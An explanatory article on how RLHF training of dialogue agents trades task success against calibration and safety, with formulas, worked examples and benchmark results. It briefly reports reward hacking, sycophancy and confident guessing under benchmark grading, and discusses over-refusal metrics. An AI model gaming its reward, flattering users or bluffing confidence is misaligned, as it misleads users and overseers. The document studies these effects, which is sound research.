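# Trade-offs between task success and calibration or safety in dialogue agents trained with human feedback

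## How dialogue agents are trained on human feedback

A dialogue agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers people in conversation. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, using a large share of what is on the internet, and then adjust it until its answers suit the people who will use it. One of the main methods of adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. RLHF usually makes an agent more useful by the raters' standards, but it can also make the agent express more confidence than its accuracy warrants or become more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. Much of the research on these side effects is about whether they are an unavoidable result of making agents more useful or whether better training could prevent them.

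A vote on a question about cake pans shows how trade-offs between task success and calibration can arise. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, one answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The other correctly explained that the sizes differ (the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117), but the voter chose the first. Surge AI, which publicised the vote, attributes the result to the wrong answer looking more confident. Surge sells human-rated data, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free public votes, and a single vote is weak evidence. But Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found the same tendency under controlled conditions with paid raters. They instructed models to answer either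 assertively or with caution and uncertainty. Raters gave the hesitant answers the lowest marks for quality and overlooked more factual errors in the assertive ones. The correct answer about the pans would probably have been even less likely to win if it had expressed uncertainty.

The data behind RLHF looks much like that vote: a prompt, two answers and a choice.

### From text prediction to a reward score

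Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush's name, then text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a further-trained version of the same base model, replied in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's terms.

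The first step in turning a pretrained language model into a dialogue agent is supervised fine-tuning. People, or nowadays often stronger models, write example answers, and the model trains on them by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word), as it did in pretraining. OpenAI used only about 10,000 examples for this step when it trained InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard one. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some basic skills, but it can't learn from demonstrations which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid.

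To give feedback, raters compare two or more candidate answers to a prompt and pick the best. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind agent trained to answer factual questions. Sparrow's raters read an unfinished dialogue and chose among several possible next turns, and the dialogue continued from their choice.

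People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer during training, so developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

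$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

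If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13; if it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or why the rater chose it. Any feature of the text that helps predict the choice will earn a higher score, including a confident tone if raters reward one.

### Reward against distance

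In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward the high scorers. Left to itself this goes wrong. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the policy exploits inaccuracies in the reward model and earns high scores with degenerate behaviour, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The objective for each prompt is

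$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Researchers estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence by sampling responses from the policy, dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The measure is asymmetric. It grows large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model almost never would, but it can stay small when the policy stops producing a type of response. Dropping a type of answer that made up a tenth of the reference model's output adds only about 0.1. Hedged answers could well be such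 a type. The penalty does discourage the policy from concentrating all its probability on a few top-scoring responses, which *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) gives as its purpose.

The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so training favours reward more strongly. In Lambert's formulas, as in many papers, β is instead the inverse quantity, the weight on the penalty, so a larger β means less pressure.

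If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would have an exact form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is optimal, we can rearrange the objective into $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^{*}$.

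Suppose, with invented numbers for the cake pans, that the reference model gives a hesitant, correct answer 60% of the time, a confident, correct one 20% of the time and a confident, wrong one 20% of the time, so it is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model gives one point for confidence and nothing for correctness. The ideal policy is then right 68% of the time at β = 1 and 58% of the time at β = 2, and its accuracy approaches 50% as β grows further. The ratio between the two confident answers stays the same because their rewards are equal.

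### Other routes to the same place

Several algorithms apply this pressure, and they differ more in machinery than in direction.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic choice for RLHF. The policy writes a response, and a second network estimates at each token how good the result will be. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability, which keeps each step small. Unlike the KL penalty, this limit compares the policy with its own previous version, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats PPO as an approximation to the exact solution above, which is good if training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough.

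Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the exact formula for the reward gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences, that term cancels, and developers can train the policy directly on the raters' pairs with the loss

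$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Raters' tastes influence DPO just as they do PPO. But DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that no rater saw.

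Best-of-N selection changes no weights. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. N, like β, sets how strongly the reward influences the output. With four samples in the cake-pan case, all four answers are hesitant only 13% of the time. Otherwise the user sees a confident answer, and half of those are wrong, so accuracy drops to about 56%, close to the result at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-N also reweights the reference model's responses, but by a power of each one's rank in the reward ordering instead of an exponential of its score.

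Since late 2024 developers have relied heavily on verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. In these domains a program can often check the result, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests, and return 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *One Framework to Rule Them All* reports that such rules have worked better than learned reward models for training reasoning models. They are also harder to exploit, and Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the KL penalty. He also describes experiments in which reinforcement learning kept the model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning did, apparently because it trains on the model's own samples, so these policies may have drifted less than the missing penalty suggests. Verifiable rewards measure only correctness, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound solution, and stated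 confidence does not affect the reward. Programs also cannot check most conversation, so recipes for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 combine verifiable rewards with learned reward models in their final stage.

### What the reward leaves out

In the cake-pan example no one penalised correct answers. Accuracy fell because the reward took no account of it and because, in the reference model's output, the rewarded trait happened to go with more errors. Shapira and colleagues make this exact. Pick any measurable trait of a response. Its average under the ideal policy differs from its average under the reference model by

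$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(\text{trait},\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big).$$

Training makes a trait more common if it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward and rarer if it correlates negatively, whether or not anyone intended the change. A trait with no correlation stays as common as it was.

So if raters do not see a quality, or see it but do not reward it, only the distance penalty protects it. That protection is weak because a given shift in probabilities incurs the same penalty whether it makes the answers less accurate or more polite.

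Raters overlook some problems when they give a text an overall score. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 texts, most of them model outputs, and had another group score each text overall from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Glaese and colleagues widened the reward for their dialogue agent, Sparrow, by adding 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Raters judged whether Sparrow followed the rules separately from which response they preferred overall, and the researchers trained it on both judgments. Raters preferred Sparrow to versions that relied on prompting alone, and it broke the rule under test in only 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. But the rules covered single responses, and training could worsen bias that appears only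 across many responses, in how the agent treats different groups of people.

Checking one reward model against another catches only some of these failures. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check exposes quirks peculiar to one reward model, but a weakness that the raters share, such as trust in a confident tone, would appear in both halves and go undetected.

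### Unavoidable trade-offs and removable side effects

Strictly, two qualities trade off only when no available model does better on both. The models for which a gain on one measure must mean a loss on another form the Pareto frontier. If training improves one quality and damages another, but the resulting model falls short of this frontier, the damage is a side effect that better training can remove.

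The training objective trades off reward against distance from the reference model. For any given KL divergence, no policy earns more average reward than the exact solution at the matching β, so more reward always requires more distance. No such theorem holds for task success and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, because neither appears in the objective. If the reward model in the earlier cake pan example adds a point for correctness to the point for confidence, then at β = 2 the policy is right 91% of the time, up from the reference model's 80%, and also sounds more confident.

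In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse. They then retrained the reward model to favour high stated confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low stated confidence on answers that raters had rejected, and ran PPO again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. The model is small and now old, but its improvement on both measures shows that the ordinary PPO model had not reached the point where better calibration requires lower accuracy.

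Proving that a trade-off is real is harder than disproving it, because a failure to find a better model may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Real trade-offs are clearest when the agent lacks the information it would need to avoid them. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about a lock, and nothing else distinguishes them, any policy that helps the locksmith more often also helps the burglar more often.

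## Measuring success, calibration and safety side by side

Researchers must score the same model on several measures to tell whether training has made it better overall or has improved one quality while worsening another. The choice of measures matters because two sensible measures of the same quality can rank models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, completion and preference

Accuracy is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly. Completion rate is the share of tasks that it finishes, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. Preference rate, or win rate, is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the agent's answer over another agent's. Measuring accuracy or completion rate requires tasks with checkable results. Raters can compare answers to almost any request, such as one for a wedding toast, but they often can't tell whether an answer is true. An agent's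 preference rate can therefore rise even as it gets more facts wrong.

Accuracy metrics score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three-quarters of them. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, which makes it the better choice for someone who plans to act on the answers.

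Testing a model only once on each prompt can also overstate its reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models solved 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Some of that drop comes simply from requiring several successes, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance each will all succeed only 89% of the time.

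High benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the capability index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

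### Three ways to read confidence

To measure calibration, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and how confident the model was. Correctness usually comes from the same grading used to measure accuracy. Confidence is harder to determine because researchers can measure it in several ways, which may give different results.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can simply look up the probability of each letter. For a longer answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

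$$P(y\mid x) = P(y_1\mid x)\times P(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times P(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers tiny values, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to make answers of different lengths comparable. It is harder to handle answers like "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that even for multiple choice, the result depends on which tokens count as the answer.

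Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem. Researchers ask the model the same question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence, so 14 matching answers out of 20 means 70%. The method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it is expensive. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, put the cost on hard reasoning questions at 100 times that of a normal evaluation. The method also fails when a model has learned a misconception so thoroughly that it repeats it every time.

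Verbalised confidence is the easiest measure to collect because it only requires a prompt asking the model to state how sure it is. It works on almost any task, and users see it, unlike token probabilities. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, it is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities in models tuned to follow instructions. However, it depends on how the request is phrased, and a poor result can mean either that the model has no good internal estimate or that it has one and doesn't report it.

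A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT answered 16.3 questions correctly on average and afterwards estimated that it had got 22.9 right. The human participants got 15.5 right and estimated 16.7. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of eight models, at 78.8% after an adjustment for lucky guesses, but its confidence did not correlate significantly with whether it was right.

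Token probabilities have another weakness when the model must choose between fixed options. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes "yes" 70% likely to be right. A base model, which imitates text, might answer "yes" 70% of the time. A model trained to earn reward for correct answers does best by always answering "yes", because each "no" lowers its expected reward. Its probability for "yes" then approaches 100%, which reflects its choice of answer rather than its confidence in that answer. A calibration plot will therefore make it look badly overconfident, even if it would have stated 70% when asked. Repeated sampling doesn't help, since all 20 samples will be "yes".

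This objection applies to the best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration, OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which used multiple-choice probabilities. The loss of calibration can still do harm, though. Pretraining directly rewards well-calibrated token probabilities. When a model loses them, users have to rely on the confidence it states, and ordinary RLHF does little to make that accurate.

### Scoring the confidence

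Suppose an agent gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 42 right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its overall accuracy is 66%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and it weights the gap by the bin's share of all $N$ answers:

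$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| = 0.6\times|0.70-0.90| + 0.4\times|0.60-0.60| = 0.12.$$

The whole error comes from the 90% group, which is right only 70% of the time. ECE also depends on the width of the bins. Overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in bins that are too wide, while bins that are too narrow contain so few answers that gaps between confidence and accuracy appear by chance.

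The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{42\times0.01 + 18\times0.81 + 24\times0.16 + 16\times0.36}{100} = 0.246.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81, so the 18 confident errors account for more than half of the total. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true belief. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$.

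AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The 66 right and 34 wrong answers form 2,244 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 42 × 16 = 672 of them and ties in 1,140, so the AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55. Random confidence would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would stay the same if an agent raised every confidence by the same amount.

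Another agent could give the same answers but state 66% confidence every time. A third could lower its 90% confidence statements to 70% and leave the rest unchanged.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| Always 66% | 66% | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 70% or 60% | 66% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |

The agent that always states 66% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. This hardly affects its Brier score, because the 70% and 60% groups are so similar that telling them apart improves the score by only 0.002. AUROC does reflect the difference, but it is the same for the original agent and the corrected one. No single number identifies the best agent here, and none of the three measures would reveal a fall in accuracy if the agent's confidence fell with it in the right way.

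### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and declining scores none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models still produce confident, plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Developers who use benchmark results to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

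They propose to penalise errors and to put the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold of the examiner's choosing. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

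This rule penalizes overconfidence. At a threshold of 75%, the first agent in the table would answer the 60 questions on which it is 90% confident and decline the other 40. It would score 42 − 18 × 3 = −12, less than if it had declined everything. Kalai and colleagues found a similar result with real models in their 2026 paper. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score the answers to SimpleQA. When the scoring was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models scored below zero.

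The researchers also tested whether ordinary grading discourages a simple remedy for hallucination. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the remedy would look harmful on an accuracy leaderboard. But the scores also imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%. When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score. For the rule with no penalty for wrong answers, however, the researchers had to change the remedy so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

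The argument establishes an incentive, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from it. OpenAI accepts in its blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Raters' preference for confident answers creates a similar incentive, which changing the benchmarks would not remove. Stating the penalty also makes the test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely tell an agent how sure it should be before it answers.

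Still, thresholds offer a way to test calibration without asking for a percentage. An evaluator repeats the questions at several thresholds and checks whether the agent declines more often, and makes fewer errors, as the threshold rises. This is what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. It also has a neat link to the Brier score. If declining earns $t$ points and an error earns 0, which creates the same incentives, then an agent that follows its stated confidence has an average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 of

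$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{Brier score}).$$

The agent gains both from knowing more and from knowing how much it knows.

### Scoring safety

Most safety measures are rates of bad behaviour on a set of test prompts, so they depend as much on the prompts as on the model.

**Toxicity** covers insults, threats and hateful language. Researchers typically sample several responses to each prompt and use a classifier to score each response's toxicity from 0 to 1. They report either the share of responses above a cutoff, often 0.5, or the average of the highest score for each prompt, since one toxic response in 25 can matter more than the other 24.

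These classifiers make errors, such as flagging harmless text that mentions a minority group or missing an insult in polite language. When toxicity is rare, false alarms can outnumber the toxic responses they catch. Suppose 1% of responses are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of harmless responses. It will flag about 2.8% of all responses, and 71% of those will be harmless. If training halves the true rate, the measured rate falls by only 14%. A model that simply avoids talking about minority groups might show a larger drop. Researchers therefore need people to check a sample of the flagged and unflagged responses from each model.

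**Rule-breaking under adversarial questioning** is the share of conversations in which a tester gets the agent to break a rule, such as one against giving medical advice. Other raters, or a language model acting as a judge, decide whether the agent broke a rule. Sparrow's 8% was such a rate. The figure means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that attack success rates also vary with the judge, the defences and what the attacker can do. They found no single protocol with several safety measures that developers apply consistently, and they recommend against merging capability and safety results into one score.

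Tests of **stereotype bias** often use questions that lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a prompt might describe a man and a woman who both took a mathematics exam and ask which of them failed. The right response is that there isn't enough information to tell. If a share $s$ of the answers that name someone follow the stereotype, the bias score is $2s-1$, which runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). Researchers can multiply this by the share of questions on which the agent names someone. An agent that names someone 20% of the time, and follows the stereotype in 80% of those cases, scores 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Tests usually include versions with enough information to answer the question, so that an agent can't do well by never naming anyone. Researchers can also change only a name or a group in a prompt and compare the responses.

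To measure **sycophancy**, researchers ask a question neutrally and then ask it again with a user's mistaken view in the prompt, or they reply to a correct answer with an unfounded objection. The score is the share of correct answers that the agent abandons. An agent that never changed its answers would get a perfect score of zero, so a good test also includes users who are right and checks whether the agent accepts their corrections.

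**Over-refusal** is how often the agent declines harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. An agent that refuses everything will produce no toxic text, break few rules and never agree with a mistaken user, and of these measures only over-refusal will show the problem. A refusal rate for harmful requests therefore needs an over-refusal rate next to it.

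### Reading a Pareto plot

A Pareto plot shows two such measures at once. Each model is a point. The horizontal axis might show the share of harmless requests it answers, and the vertical axis the share of harmful requests it refuses. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores higher on both measures. Researchers can draw a curve instead of a single point by training copies of a model at several values of β, the optimisation pressure. A new training method that moves the whole curve up and to the right has removed a side effect, while one that only moves the agent along the old curve has traded one quality for the other.

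Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a real example of measuring accuracy and calibration together. The prompt asks for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. The benchmark's calibration error resembles ECE, but it is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The agent with an ECE of 12% in the worked example would have an error of 15.5% on this scale.

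Han and colleagues reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 8.0% and a calibration error of 83, while its successor o3 had an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34. Both measures improved, but o3 had not become good at recognising its own errors. Its average confidence was 55%, compared with o1's 93%, and on a test where models fail most questions, lower confidence reduces the calibration error even if the model is no better at picking out its right answers. When the researchers replaced o3's confidences with random numbers, the error was 36, not significantly different from 34. They also saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy, which suggests an AUROC not far above 0.5.

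The same habit hurt o3's calibration on easy questions. It answered 96.7% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems correctly, with an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score, the error fell to 9, although o3 still gave no explanation. Its confidence was somewhat informative, since it averaged lower on the hard benchmark than on GSM8K.

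By December 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20. These two models form the Pareto frontier among those for which the leaderboard gives both figures. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 46.4%, within the margin of error of the runner-up's, but a much higher calibration error of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with an accuracy of 44.3% and a calibration error of 38, is less accurate and worse calibrated than the runner-up.

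Calibration errors are much lower than in early 2025, when most were above 70, but part of the drop is automatic, because even random confidence scores produce lower errors as accuracy approaches 50%. Random scores spread evenly from 0% to 100% would give the most accurate model an error of about 29, ten points lower than its actual 39. The runner-up's error of 20 is better than that baseline.

The benchmark also exaggerates overconfidence to some extent. Its makers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models had failed them. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a tenth of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, and a test made up only of those failures would make it look severely overconfident. The makers didn't use newer models to select the questions, but those models may share some of the older ones' mistakes. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because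 they cause confident correct answers to be marked wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the makers have since been revising the questions.

Few developers publish pairs of figures like these. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a methodological flaw. This would be easy for most benchmarks, because the answers are already graded and eliciting the model's confidence takes one more line in the prompt. Developers would need to report the Brier score or AUROC alongside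 ECE, because an agent can get a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

Even with complete figures for commercial models, researchers couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI could have changed the data, the rewards and the amount of reasoning between o1 and o3, and any of these might explain the difference in calibration. To isolate RLHF, researchers need checkpoints of the same model, saved after pretraining (the base model), after supervised fine-tuning and after increasing amounts of RLHF. They also need a test that suits every checkpoint. A base model may respond to a request for its confidence with another exam question, so researchers often compare it with later checkpoints on multiple-choice token probabilities, where the forced-choice problem is most severe. Verbalised confidence largely avoids that problem, but it works reliably only for checkpoints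 that have learned to follow instructions.

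## Why maximising reward makes answer probabilities overconfident

RLHF can make a model's answer probabilities overconfident even if the reward is perfectly accurate and no rater prefers a confident tone. In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right, but in reward training it gets more reward by moving probability to its best answer, however doubtful that answer is.

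### Why pretraining tends to calibrate

For each token, the pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the first is right with probability $q$. A model that gives it probability $p$ has an expected loss of

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

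which is smallest at $p=q$. If the first answer is right 60% of the time and the model gives it 70%, the expected loss is 0.696. Giving it 60% would lower the loss to 0.673, so further training should push the probability that way.

That argument covers multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. A longer answer can be worded in many ways, so it is less obvious that a model trained token by token would also be calibrated about the answer's meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why such models often are. They sample 50 answers to each question and measure confidence by how much the answers agree.

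Their theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no simple correction of its confidence would lower its loss on the same questions. A correction is a rule, such as "whenever confidence is 70%, reduce it to 60%", that scales the probability of every wording of the most common answer.

The reason fits in one formula. Take all the questions on which the model's confidence is $c$, and let $a$ be the share that it gets right. Multiply the probability of the most common answer by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The average loss changes by

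$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\big(c\,e^{\tau}+1-c\big)-a\,\tau.$$

At $\tau=0$ the slope of this curve is $c-a$, the gap between confidence and accuracy. The curve bends upward everywhere, so its lowest point is at $\tau=0$ only if $c=a$. The loss would fall with a slightly negative $\tau$ if the model is overconfident, and with a slightly positive $\tau$ if it is underconfident.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that real models have no such corrections left. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues add two steps, supported by partial proofs and experiments. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and they argue that a correction is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. To reduce its confidence in "Paris" from 70% to 60%, a network must already have some internal estimate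 that it will answer "Paris" 70% of the time. That is plausible for a question about capitals, but much less so for a mathematics problem whose answer emerges only after a page of working.

The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to produce the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question. Where the add-on did this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

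### What an accurate reward does to the probabilities

Suppose a model faces many similar questions and, on each, assigns a probability of 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B. A is right on 70% of the questions and B on 30%, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Now let the reward for each answer equal its chance of being right, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and set the optimisation pressure β to 7.5.

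The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so the odds of A over B grow by a factor of $e^{7.5\times(0.7-0.3)}=e^{3}$, or about 20. The odds rise from 2.3 to 47, which raises A's probability from 70% to 98%.

| | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 70% | 98% |
| How often A is right | 70% | 70% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 points | 28 points |
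| Success of a sampled answer | 58% | 69% |
| Average log loss | 0.61 | 1.18 |

A sampled answer is now right 69% of the time (0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3), so the model has become more useful. It has also become badly overconfident, even though the reward was perfectly accurate for both answers.

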